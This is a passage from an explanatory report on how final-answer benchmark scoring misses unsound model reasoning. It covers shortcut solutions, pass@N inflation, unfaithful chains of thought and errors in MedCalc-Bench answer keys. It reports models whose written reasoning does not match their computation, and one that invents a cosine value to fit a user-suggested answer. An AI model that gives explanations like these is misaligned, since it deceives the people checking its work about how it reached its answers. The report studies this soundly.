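Easier problems could explain the gap between 83% and 63%. A model can do some arithmetic without writing it down, and it will manage this more often on easier problems. If miracle steps were mostly on the easier benchmarks, the gap would appear even without memorisation. Comparing the two groups within a single benchmark would test this. It would also help to have the figure for soundly solved problems, because if the answer was in the top 64 for 83% of those too, the 83% would not distinguish miracle steps from sound solutions. The sample is also small. If the comparison used the 21 miracle steps in the taxonomy, the 20-point gap amounts to about four solutions.

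A direct test would change the numbers in a question so that a remembered answer is no longer correct. Another test is to use questions written after the model was trained, as Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues did in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They looked for illogical steps in correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition, leaving out questions with easily guessed answers. They had a model flag suspect steps, then reviewed the flagged solutions by hand. On the 2024 exam, which came out after the models' training data ended, this procedure flagged 17 solutions, and the manual review confirmed 14.

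In one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every positive integer n for which some positive integers a, b and c satisfy 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. The only such n is 1. Claude gave an example for n = 1, tried one combination for n = 2, which failed, and then said that "careful examination" ruled out every n from 2 upwards, but its solution contains no such examination. A proof would have to show that for any larger n, a, b and c share a factor that can be divided out endlessly, which is impossible. Claude also misstated its example for n = 1. It gave a = 3, b = 3 and c = 2, which makes the left side 15 and the right side 8, but then calculated with b = 2 and c = 3, which works.

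Memory of the exam cannot explain these shortcuts, so an unexplained jump to a correct answer does not by itself show that a model had seen the answer. The small Qwen model could still have relied on memory, since it is a different system working on older questions.

### Explanations that do not describe the computation

A careful reader could find a fault in each of these solutions. A solution can also have no errors and still not describe how the model got its answer.

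Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers identified parts of the network that respond to particular concepts and mapped how those parts affect one another. They found that one internal path estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. That method is valid, but the model did not use it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from text written by people and learned to do addition separately.

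The same researchers compared a case where the model's written steps matched its internal computation with one where they did not. To find the square root of 0.64, the model computed the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, as it had written. In the other case, it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it could not calculate the cosine. A user had suggested 4 as the final answer, so the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and writing 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the internal components for 4 and 5, the output moved away from 0.8.

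The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, so anyone with a calculator can catch the invented value. If the user had suggested 3.776, however, working backwards would have produced 0.755. Every line of the solution would then have been correct, so a reader can detect this kind of fabrication only when the suggested answer is wrong.

Tracing is far too slow for routine grading. Anthropic reports that it takes a few hours of human work even for prompts of tens of words, and that it captures only a fraction of the computation. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful explanations without tracing, by asking the same question in two opposite forms. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and one of those answers gave the correct reason that a place in the northern hemisphere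 cannot be south of a place in the southern. By the same reasoning, the salt flat is south of the river. But when they asked whether it is, the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, and one of those answers gave the reason that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

On a benchmark that contained only the first question, the model would score 99%, and a grader reading its argument about hemispheres would find nothing wrong with it. But the model dropped that argument on the second question, where it supported answering yes, so the argument cannot have been the whole reason for the first answer.

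Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two forms differed by at least 50 points and the errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on that type of question. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. Many of the unfaithful pairs may have an innocent explanation, which is that different wording leads a model to recall different facts, but in a median of 18% the model changed its argument while using the same facts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used counterfactual experiments to find further cases in a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. In some of them, the written reasoning leaves out an important part of the cause of a choice without making any false claim about it.

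### Valid steps and steps that matter

A grader can ask whether the written steps are valid, meaning that they are correct and together support the answer. Whether those steps caused the answer is a separate question. Carrying the 1 is a valid way to add 36 and 59, but the model didn't use it to get its sum.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes the distinction precise for a problem with a question, one written step and an answer. Comparing the step and the answer with the correct ones tests whether the solution is consistent. But a model can pass that test by getting the answer directly from the question and writing a suitable step that it doesn't use. To test whether the model uses the step, an experimenter has to change the step and leave the question alone. The answer will change to match the new step if the model works from it, and stay the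 same if it doesn't.

Validity can be partly checked from the text alone. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) removed the final answer from models' solutions to multiple-choice questions and asked an evaluator which option the remaining reasoning supported. A correct answer counts as unsupported if the evaluator picks a different option or none. This catches a model that argues for one option and then chooses another, but it misses a miracle step that occurs before the end, because the remaining text already contains the answer. The automatic evaluator also disagreed with the human consensus on 9 of 24 test cases, so it is poorly suited to measuring inconsistency as rare as the 0.9% to 3.1% it found in English, depending on the model.

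To test whether a model's answer depends on its written steps, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in correct solutions (changing a 2 to a 7, for example), deleted everything after it and made the model continue. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, only 3.9% of the continuations by a small open model, Gemma 2 9B, ended in a wrong answer. In 94.5%, the model reached the right answer without mentioning the error. The split between silent recoveries and explicit corrections depends heavily on the judge's instructions, but the 3.9% figure does not.

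Each of those silent recoveries is a false positive that the experiment produced deliberately. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of more difficult reasoning tasks, 40.9% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer. When Jia and Mu altered numbers in that collection's multi-step arithmetic problems, the figure was 64.5%. Final-answer scoring is therefore most likely to miss a wrong step on easy questions, where the model can do without the step. However, the model can see the question throughout, so a recovery shows only that it could manage without the original step. It may still have used that step the first time.

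Tests that delete steps are similarly hard to interpret. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and counted how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, it changed for 8.8% of the sentences with GPT-5.4, 4.8% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 87.5% with o4-mini. They call low rates a sign of decorative reasoning and high rates a sign of genuine reasoning. But a low rate could also mean that the other sentences contain the same information or that the model redoes the missing step.

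The high rate for o4-mini is more doubtful. In a companion test on film reviews, Basu and Chakraborty gave each model a single sentence of its reasoning and checked whether it reached the same verdict. The only verdicts were positive and negative, so random guessing would match about half the time, but o4-mini matched 1.6% of the time. Many of its outputs were probably not usable verdicts. If the same fault affected the deletion test, it would have made the sentences look more necessary than they were.

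Some steps in a solution may not affect the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, estimated how likely a model was to give each answer after every step of its reasoning. Typically the model switched between guesses, then settled on one answer with high confidence, often within a single step and well before the reasoning ended. The later steps did not change the probability of that answer. Stopping once the model had settled shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. A grader could see an error in the later steps, but it would not change the answer, much like the slip in the optional check of the reflection problem.

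Researchers disagree about how far this applies to the newest models. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes experiments in which Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text and found no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the company's model reasons "like a human would", and that some well-known negative results from Apple came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. The Apple results concerned accuracy, so even if Bubeck is right about them, it remains unclear whether a model's written reasoning causes its answer. This is hard for outsiders to test because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains of thought.

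Stepwise evaluation, which scores the parts of a solution separately, can test whether the written reasoning is valid. Given the right criteria, it would catch the missed confusion in the pneumonia score, the miscounted rounds and the invented cosine. It would pass the carried 1 and the argument about hemispheres, because both are correct. Checking validity is usually enough for a single calculation. If a dose calculation is valid, a doctor can check it line by line, and the dose is right however the model computed it.

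A correct answer is not enough to predict how the model will handle the next patient. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. To find out whether a model's answer depends on a particular argument, a tester has to change the question so that the argument leads to a different answer, as Arcuschin's team did by swapping the river and the salt flat.

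## How often credited answers rest on unsound reasoning

### Early counts

In 2022 Google built Minerva, a language model trained further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, its developers, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), report testing it on MATH, a set of 12,000 school and competition problems. Their program could check only the final answers, so they read the solutions to a sample of 20 questions from each of five difficulty levels themselves. They found incomplete or incorrect reasoning in under 5% of the solutions with right answers at levels 1 and 3, 10% at level 2, 15% at level 4 and 30% at level 5. These rates are coarse, since 30% probably means six solutions out of 20.

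Overall, an estimated 8% of Minerva's correct answers rested on unsound reasoning. The plain average of the five difficulty levels is about 11%, but the estimate weights each level by how often Minerva answered correctly, which gives easy questions more weight. A model with the same rate at each level but better scores on hard questions would have a higher overall rate.

In *CHAMP*, Mao, Kim and Zhou (2024) found a much larger gap. They collected 270 high-school competition problems, gave each to one of four models, and marked the first wrong step in every solution.

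| Model | Right final answer | Fully correct solution | Credited answers with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 56.7% | 22.4% | 61% |
| GPT-4 | 54.4% | 17.6% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.3% | 6.0% | 83% |
| PaLM 2 Medium | 19.1% | 1.5% | 92% |

The questions explain part of the gap. Many began as proof problems, which Mao and colleagues rewrote to have a checkable answer. "Prove that n⁴ + 4ⁿ is never prime for n > 1" became a question about how many n from 1 to 99 make the expression prime. The answer is one, which a model can reach by finding that n = 1 works and guessing that no other n does. Always giving the most common answer for each type of question would have scored 33.0%.

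Mao and colleagues also gave the models hints. GPT-4's share of fully correct solutions rose from 17.6% to 33.8%, but its final-answer score did not reflect this improvement in reasoning and barely changed, from 54.4% to 52.9%.

### Many attempts at one question

Developers can often raise a model's score without retraining it by drawing many solutions to each question and choosing among them. This is a form of inference scaling, which means using more computing power when answering. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also removes false positives. They drew up to 256 solutions per question from open Llama and Qwen models on three sets of competition problems. In some runs a second model scored whole solutions, and in others it scored partial ones to steer the search. Human annotators then checked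 the chosen solutions for missing steps, faulty logic, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts, but could ignore minor slips that did not affect the answer.

Sampling more solutions generally raised both the final-answer score and the share of sound solutions, but the gap between them remained. One solution to an AIME problem lists steps such as "derive a formula" and "simplify the formula", contains no formula, and ends with the correct answer, 245. Another problem requires the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The model gives the sum as 3.318 instead of 3.847, but gets credit because the whole-number part is 3 either way.

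False positives were more common on harder problems, and more common in the general-purpose Llama models than in Qwen's mathematical ones. A small Qwen model got 25 of the 90 AIME problems right (27.8%), and 4 of those answers (16.0%) were false positives. A related model trained only on rewards for right final answers got 27 right (30.0%), and 7 of those (25.9%) were false positives. The training may well have encouraged unsound solutions, but with counts this small, chance could also explain the difference.

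The problem is worse under pass@N, which counts a question as solved if any of N attempts reaches the right answer. Suppose a model always solves 40 of 100 questions soundly. It has no sound method for the other 60, but each attempt at one of these still has a 1% chance of reaching the right answer.

| Attempts per question | Questions credited | Credited without any sound solution |
|---|---|---|
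| 1 | 40.6 | 1.5% |
| 16 | 48.9 | 18% |
| 256 | 95.4 | 58% |

The score more than doubles, although the model can solve no more questions than before. Minerva shows the same effect, reaching 84.5% on MATH with 256 attempts. Lewkowycz and colleagues read solutions to questions that only one attempt had answered correctly, found that about 30% were false positives, and concluded only that the true score was above 68%.

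A related limit applies when a model generates solutions until a checker accepts one. If each attempt at a question has probability s of being sound and probability u of being unsound but accepted by the checker, then a fraction s / (s + u) of the accepted solutions are sound, and using more computing power to make more attempts does not raise that fraction. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* makes this argument for computer programs, where incomplete tests accept some wrong programs.

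### A definition of shortcuts

In August 2026 Ren and colleagues, a team at Alibaba, published the largest of these counts, which concerns shortcut solutions. They count a right answer as a shortcut if an essential step relies on a strategy that experts would not accept for that question, and they apply three tests:

- The shortcut must replace a step that the question was meant to test. Guessing an incidental value does not count.
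- It must avoid the ability that the question targets. A legitimate method that differs from the reference solution does not count.
- The reasoning must fail to establish the answer independently, for example by showing only that a guess fits some of the conditions.

Two chemistry solutions, one judged sound and the other a shortcut, illustrate the distinction. In both, the model has to identify a salt and tries out a compound. In the sound solution, it first uses the data to derive an equation linking the masses of the metal and the rest of the salt, then tries iron, checks every condition and rules out the alternatives. In the shortcut, it recalls thallium sulfate and checks that thallium makes up 81% of its mass. It never calculates the figure for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so it has not shown that the data exclude them.

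Ren and colleagues sort shortcuts into five strategies and a residual group. The percentages are shares of all the shortcuts found in each subject.

| Strategy | What the model does | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical search | Closes in on the answer by repeated calculation | 9.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Enumeration | Tries candidates, often stopping at the first that fits | 7.2% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
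| Pattern guessing | Extends a pattern from a few cases without proof | 8.4% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Formula guessing | Writes down a formula it should have derived | 44.0% | 65.5% | 18.8% |
| Answer guessing | Proposes an answer and checks only that it fits | 24.7% | 11.5% | 60.1% |
| Other | For example, drops a condition and solves an easier problem | 6.7% | 18.7% | 14.5% |

A typical formula guess comes from a physics question about the shape of a hanging elastic rope. The model gets stuck on the tension analysis, writes "let's recall known fact", correctly states that the curve is a parabola and adds a two-line justification. The breakdown by strategy is less reliable than the total, because an early version of the automatic judge chose the same category as the human experts for only 47.8% of the shortcuts that both had found.

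### Rates by difficulty and by model

The main collection holds 3,528 solutions by eleven models to questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The questions come from olympiads and similar contests, and from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions written by experts. A panel of three language models voted on whether each solution took a shortcut, without seeing the reference answer. When Ren and colleagues compared the panel with human experts on 300 solutions, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the other solutions. They therefore call their rates lower bounds. This is safe only where shortcuts are common, because wrong flags could outnumber misses in a group of mostly sound solutions.

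They also ran the panel on 603 solutions to easy textbook problems.

| | Easy | Contest | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.5% | 38.3% | 41.3% |
| Physics | 2.0% | 15.9% | 26.9% |
| Chemistry | 3.9% | 32.5% | 39.4% |
| All subjects | 2.2% | 28.3% | 37.4% |
| All subjects, strongest current versions only | 2.2% | 16.1% | 26.3% |

The table gives shares of all solutions, including those with wrong answers, although the definition covers only those with right answers. The mix of models also affects the rise, because only strong models were given the easy problems, while the harder columns include weak ones such as GPT-4.1. The last row removes most of that difference and still shows a rise, though a smaller one.

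The rate depends on more than difficulty. It was only 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark, compared with 42% on the mathematics questions in HLE. Ren and colleagues suggest that the form of the answer also matters, because a model can search for a whole number more easily than for the algebraic formulas that PHYBench requires.

The share of credited answers that rest on a shortcut bears more directly on a benchmark score. It ran from 8.2% to 44.1%. Ren and colleagues use it to calculate derivation-adjusted accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly without a shortcut:

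derivation-adjusted accuracy = final-answer score × (1 − share of credited answers that use a shortcut)

For GPT-5.5, this is 48.1% × (1 − 0.210), or 38.0%.

| Model | Final-answer score | Credited answers using a shortcut | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% | 1st to 3rd |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% | 2nd to 1st |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% | 3rd to 5th |
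| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% | 5th to 2nd |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% | None |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 19.5% | 30.1% | None |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% | None |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% | None |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% | None |

The adjustment reorders four of the top five models and leaves the rest in place. GPT-5.5 originally led Kimi-K3 by only about four questions, so the order at the top was already uncertain. The new order is uncertain too. Gemini is on the panel and could not judge its own work, so its solutions counted as shortcuts only if both remaining judges agreed, while for most other models two votes out of three were enough. This probably lowered Gemini's shortcut rate. Kimi-K3 failed to respond to 7.2% of the questions. If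 its scores leave those questions out, counting them as failures would reduce its adjusted accuracy to about 38.7%, behind Gemini and barely ahead of GPT-5.5.

Ren and colleagues write that the share of credited answers using shortcuts "grows steeply as models weaken". The table supports this only for the bottom two models. GPT-5.2 scores less than half as high as GPT-5.5, yet a slightly lower share of its credited answers use shortcuts. GPT-4.1's 44.1% stands out, but it is based on only about 30 credited answers.

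### Newer versions of the same model

Comparing different companies' models mixes ability with differences in training, so Ren and colleagues also compared successive versions within three families. A single judge from outside the family scored every version on the same 289 questions. The shortcut rate, again counting wrong answers, changed as follows:

- GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4: 49.5%, 39.1%, 37.0%
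- Gemini Pro 2.5, 3 and 3.1: 20.7%, 14.9%, 13.4%
- Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8: 50.3%, 43.2%, 20.4%, 35.2%

Each model family had its own judge, so rates can be compared only within a family. The rate fell with each new version except Claude Opus 4.8, which also had a lower final-answer score than its predecessor.

The reversal affects the benchmark score less than these figures suggest. In the main collection, the rate among all solutions rose from 20.9% for Opus 4.7 to 38.2% for Opus 4.8, but among credited answers it rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Opus 4.8 took many more shortcuts, but most of the additional ones led to wrong answers, which got no credit.

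### Forbidding shortcuts

Telling a model not to take shortcuts should produce more proper derivations if it could have derived the answers anyway, and should only make it lose credit if it could not. Ren and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using four sets of instructions on a mixture of contest and HLE questions. All four sets allowed the model to abstain by stating that it could not solve the problem rigorously.

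| Instructions | Final-answer score | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve step by step (standard) | 41.5% | 34.7% | 0.0% |
| Avoid a list of forbidden shortcuts | 38.3% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Prove that the answer is the only possible one | 37.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| Derive the answer, but search where search is the intended method | 39.8% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Name the method first, then label each key step as derived or guessed | 33.3% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

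Under the three milder sets, the final-answer score fell by 1.7 to 3.9 points and adjusted accuracy hardly changed. This fits the view that the models mostly could not derive those answers. On contest mathematics alone, requiring a proof that the answer was unique raised adjusted accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models could sometimes derive answers to easier questions when told to.

The strictest instructions reduced sound answers as well as unsound ones. The final-answer score fell by 8.2 points and adjusted accuracy by 3.4, so about two-fifths of the loss came from answers that the panel had no objection to. The models abstained more often, but the share of attempted questions that they answered correctly and without shortcuts was 40.4%, the same as under the instructions that allowed search where appropriate.

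Ren and colleagues wrote the instructions from the same expert labels they used to tune the panel of judges, which biases the experiment in the instructions' favour. The instructions in effect described what the judges would look for, so some of the fall in detected shortcuts may come from solutions that look more like derivations but are no sounder.

### Valid solutions counted as shortcuts

The count includes some sound solutions, such as the search for six consecutive primes, where the matching product proved the answer. Ren and colleagues write that this example meets all their criteria, but it does not meet the last one, which requires that the reasoning fail to establish the answer.

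A shortcut rate of 21% therefore does not mean that 21% of the credited answers are unsupported. Some shortcuts leave other answers open, as with the thallium salt, while others still support the answer, as with the primes. Someone who only needs the right answer should worry about the first kind but can accept the second, though anyone testing whether the model can do number theory has reason to discount both.

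The strategy table gives a rough idea of how many flagged solutions resemble the primes example. Numerical search and enumeration are the strategies most likely to settle a question, but they make up about 11% of the shortcuts across the three subjects, and some of those searches stopped early. Formula and answer guessing are far more common and usually leave a gap in the argument. Valid proofs by an unwanted method are therefore probably a small minority, though this is uncertain because the categories are unreliable.

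Derivation-adjusted accuracy also gives credit to some flawed solutions. The judges' guidelines distinguish honest errors from shortcuts, so a real attempt at a derivation can pass despite a mistake. Ren and colleagues ran a separate step checker on 117 solutions with correct final answers and no shortcuts, and it reported slips in 53.0% of them, though some of those reports may be false alarms.

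The measure does not carry over to medical calculation. It counts recalling the curve in the rope question as a shortcut, but the sodium question is partly a test of recalling the Hillier equation. Ren and colleagues advise against using the measure in subjects where recall is the intended method. An early version of their judge flagged 75.5% of the solutions to general-knowledge questions.

Errors in the answer key also distort these rates. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a review by physicists of benchmarks including PHYBench and the physics part of HLE, both of which supplied questions for the shortcut study. Most of the apparent errors that the physicists examined in HLE came from faulty questions or reference answers. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 78.7% on the HLE questions that remained after the review, up from 47.3% on the original set. A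 sound solution marked wrong because of a faulty key is left out of the shortcut share, which counts only credited answers. If 8 of a model's 40 credited answers use shortcuts, the share is 20%. If the key wrongly rejected another 10 sound answers, the true share is 8 out of 50, or 16%.

### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six open models cases to decide under written rules, such as contract terms, and checked whether their reasoning stated every ground that the decision required. Between 24.8% and 76.7% of the correct decisions lacked a complete and correct set of grounds. A solution can fail this check even if every step is right, for example when a model rejects a claim for one sufficient reason but leaves out another that the reference requires.

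*SEABED* (2026) covers questions about audio recordings from Southeast Asia. A correct answer counts as a "lucky guess" if the recording contradicts the model's stated reasoning or does not support it. The lucky-guess rate was 8.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 15.0% for GPT-Audio 1.5 and 26.1% for MERaLiON-3-10B. Another language model did the labelling, and the researchers spot-checked only a small sample.

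Of the three, *Reasoning Jury* (2026) is the closest to calculation. It used several models to look for defects in solutions to the 2026 AIME. The model under test, Nemotron 3 Super, answered 80% of the problems correctly. Its solutions with correct answers had an average of 0.99 defects each, of which 0.17 were fatal, compared with 4.86 and 2.31 for those with wrong answers. The average of 0.17 means that at most 17% of the solutions with correct answers had a fatal defect, and the true share is lower if some had more than one.

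The table sets out the studies that report a share of credited answers.

| Study | What counts as a fault | Questions | Share of credited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewkowycz and colleagues | Incomplete or incorrect reasoning | School and competition mathematics | 8% |
| Mao and colleagues | Any objective error | Competition problems, many with guessable answers | 61% to 92% |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | Errors and missing steps, apart from minor slips | AIME, two small models | 16% and 26% |
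| Ren and colleagues | A shortcut at an essential step | Contest problems and HLE | 8.2% to 44.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues | A missing or wrong ground for the decision | Policies, contracts, regulations and transactions | 24.8% to 76.7% |
| *SEABED* | Reasoning that the recording does not support | Audio | 8.7% to 26.1% |

Averaging the last column would be meaningless because the same solution could pass in one row and fail in another. The primes example would pass as error-free under Mao and colleagues' rule and fail under Ren and colleagues', while a sound derivation with a harmless slip could do the reverse. The choice of questions affects the figures just as much. The 14% to 48% that Mang and colleagues found in leading models came from 32 questions picked because a small model had reached the right answers only by unsound reasoning.

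The rates are also hard to compare across models of different ages. On a fixed set of questions, newer versions mostly take fewer shortcuts, but once models can solve a benchmark, researchers move on to harder ones, where shortcuts are more common. Minerva's 8% and GPT-5.5's 21.0% are therefore not evidence that the problem has grown since 2022. Testing that would require giving old and new models the same questions and grading them by the same rule, as Ren and colleagues did for versions released within a much shorter period.

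## Checking the answer key and the reference formulas

Final-answer scoring only needs an answer key with the right number, but stepwise evaluation also needs the right formula and inputs. If any of these is wrong, the evaluation will mark correct reasoning as wrong and pass a model that makes the same mistake as the key.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, describe a MedCalc-Bench question that asks for a patient's albumin-corrected anion gap, a blood measure that helps doctors explain excess acid. The notes give a haemoglobin of 17.1 g/dL but no albumin. GPT-4, which extracted the inputs for the answer key, recorded the 17.1 as albumin, a level that is physically impossible. The error survived the check by medical professionals that Khandekar and colleagues report. The formula adds 2.5 for every g/dL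 of albumin below 4, so the reference answer became

136 − 101 − 5 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75

A model would match the key at every step if it made the same mistake as the key and took haemoglobin for albumin, but it would be marked wrong on both the inputs and the answer if it pointed out that albumin was missing.

Errors like this distort the comparison between the two kinds of score. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 100 questions have a wrong key. A model solves 70 questions soundly, 56 where the key is right and 14 where it is wrong. It also gets credit for 8 unsound solutions whose answers fall within the tolerance, and for 3 in which it makes the same mistake as the key. Its final-answer score is 67%. Stepwise evaluation with the same key rejects the 8 but still accepts the 3 and fails the 14, which gives 59%. The model reasons soundly on 70% of the questions, so both scores are too low,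 but the drop makes the final-answer score look too high. Evaluators therefore need to make sure the key is right before they score the steps.

### Three audits of MedCalc-Bench

| Audit | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1,048 test cases, reviewed by hand | 108 cases removed |
| Krohn-Grimberghe | Code of all 55 calculators | Over 20 errors |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,047 test cases, reviewed and recalculated by a language model | 279 cases flagged, 286 after recalculation |

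The results are not in the same units, because one coding error can affect every case for a calculator or none.

Wang and colleagues had clinicians check every questionable case. The largest group they removed was 46 cases with negative answers (their appendix gives the total as 45 but lists 46). MedCalc-Bench stores a lower and an upper limit for each answer, at 0.95 and 1.05 times the reference answer. For a reference answer of −20, the lower limit is −19 and the upper limit is −21. No number can satisfy both, so every answer fails, including the reference answer. Calculating the tolerance from the absolute value of the reference answer avoids this.

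Another group concerns QTc, a measure of the heart's electrical cycle adjusted for heart rate. The question asked for seconds, but the key was in milliseconds. With a key of 420, a model that correctly answered 0.42 would have failed, while one that ignored the requested unit and answered in milliseconds could have passed.

The benchmark used wrong rules for two clinical scores. APACHE II measures how ill an intensive-care patient is, partly from the alveolar-arterial gradient, which shows how poorly oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood. The published rule gives 3 points for a gradient from 350 to 499 mmHg and 4 points for 500 or more. The benchmark also gave 4 points for 350 to 499, one too many. The Caprini score estimates the risk of a blood clot. The benchmark gave every woman a point that the published rule reserves for pregnancy and certain other obstetric conditions. Clinical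 scores have to match the answer key exactly, so a correct solution is marked wrong if the key has even one extra point.

Wang and colleagues also removed every due-date case, because of a mistyped equation, and one case about a sore-throat score. Their list includes all the cases for four calculators (20 each, by Khandekar and colleagues' counts), the 46 negative answers and the sore-throat case. That makes 127 cases rather than 108, so some probably appear under two headings. The clean-up was probably also incomplete. Wang and colleagues later drew 52 solutions for human review and had to discard six, at least some because the reference answer was wrong.

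The gradient rule affects only some patients, but a second fault in the APACHE II calculator supports removing all of its cases. Krohn-Grimberghe, who compared each calculator's code with its clinical source and wrote tests for it, found that the APACHE II code stored severe organ failure under one name and looked it up under another, so no patient got the points for chronic illness. The Charlson Comorbidity Index, which adds up points for long-term illnesses, had a similar fault. Its code contained the misspelling "liver_diease", so it never found the entry for liver disease and gave no points for it. Faults like these are easy to miss because the program still produces a plausible total.

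The code for the 2021 CKD-EPI equation used the women's constant of 0.7 for men, instead of 0.9. For the 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.3 mg/dL, this gives an eGFR of 46.5 instead of the correct 62.9. A correct answer would fail by a wide margin, and the key would put him well below the threshold of 60.

Corrections to an answer key need the same tests as the key itself, and at least one of Krohn-Grimberghe's is doubtful. The CURB-65 pneumonia score gives a point for urea above 7 mmol/L, which is 19.6 mg/dL in the units American laboratories use. The original code gave the point above 19 mg/dL, and Krohn-Grimberghe changed this to above 20. A patient with exactly 20 mg/dL meets the published criterion but does not get the point under the new rule.

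Some faults also remained in MedCalc-Bench Verified, the corrected successor. GPT-5.2-Thinking failed 58 of the cases it attempted. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 29 of these failures to the model and 19 to the key or the grading, including 10 to the APACHE II fault, and left the other 10 undecided. The 19 are less than 2% of the 1,100 test cases but about a third of the model's failures. As models improve, faults in the key account for a growing share of their apparent errors.

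### Recalculating the whole key

Ye and colleagues audited the original test set in three phases. In the first, they ran Gemini 2.5 Pro five times on each case. In each run, the model read the case, its reference answer and the derivation, searched the web for the scoring rule, and judged whether the answer was sound. The researchers flagged a case if at least four runs found a clinically significant error. They flagged 279 cases (26.6%), across 40 of the 55 calculators.

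Next, the same model calculated new answers from only the notes and the question, using web search and Python. The five runs agreed closely enough to give a new answer for 887 cases. In 220 of these, the new answer differed from the original by more than 5%, and in 66 the model concluded that the question had no valid answer. These 286 cases make up 27.3% of the test set.

Finally, three physicians divided up 50 cases with large disagreements and recalculated them, mostly without seeing either answer. Their results agreed with the new answer in 37 cases (74%) and with the original in 10 (20%). For most clinical scores, Ye and colleagues counted a difference of one point as agreement, so even the 20% may overstate how often the original key was right.

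Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the reference answers are likely to be wrong or impossible to compute, but "at least" is too strong. If the original answer is right in a fifth of the 286 cases, as it was in the physicians' sample, about 229 are wrong, or 22% of the test set, which would still be a serious fault. The true figure could be lower, because the physicians reviewed the sharpest disagreements, or higher, because 160 cases never got a new answer. The close match between 26.6% and 27.3% adds little support, since the same model produced both figures and could have misread the same rules twice.

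Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on 887 cases with the original key, and 16 to 23 points higher on the same cases with the new one. Some of the rise may come from shared mistakes, because another language model produced most of the new key with similar tools. Scores also depend on the benchmark release. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.6% on the original benchmark and 80.5% on version 1.2, although about 70% of the test material had changed between the two.

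A wrong key also affects training. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the same 4,593 cases, rewarding one copy for matching the original key and the other for matching the new one. Before training, the model scored 28% on the physicians' 50 cases.

| Test | Trained on original key | Trained on new key |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases, physicians' answers | 38.4% | 51.9% |
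| 887 cases, new key | 62.6% | 71.4% |

The physicians' cases were chosen because the two keys disagreed on them, so the gap of 13.5 points there, or about seven cases, is close to the largest effect one could expect. The test on the 887 cases favours the second copy, because it used the same kind of answers as that copy's training. The new key clearly helped, but mostly on the questions it had corrected. On three other medical test sets, it added only about one point.

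### Correct answers that the grader rejects

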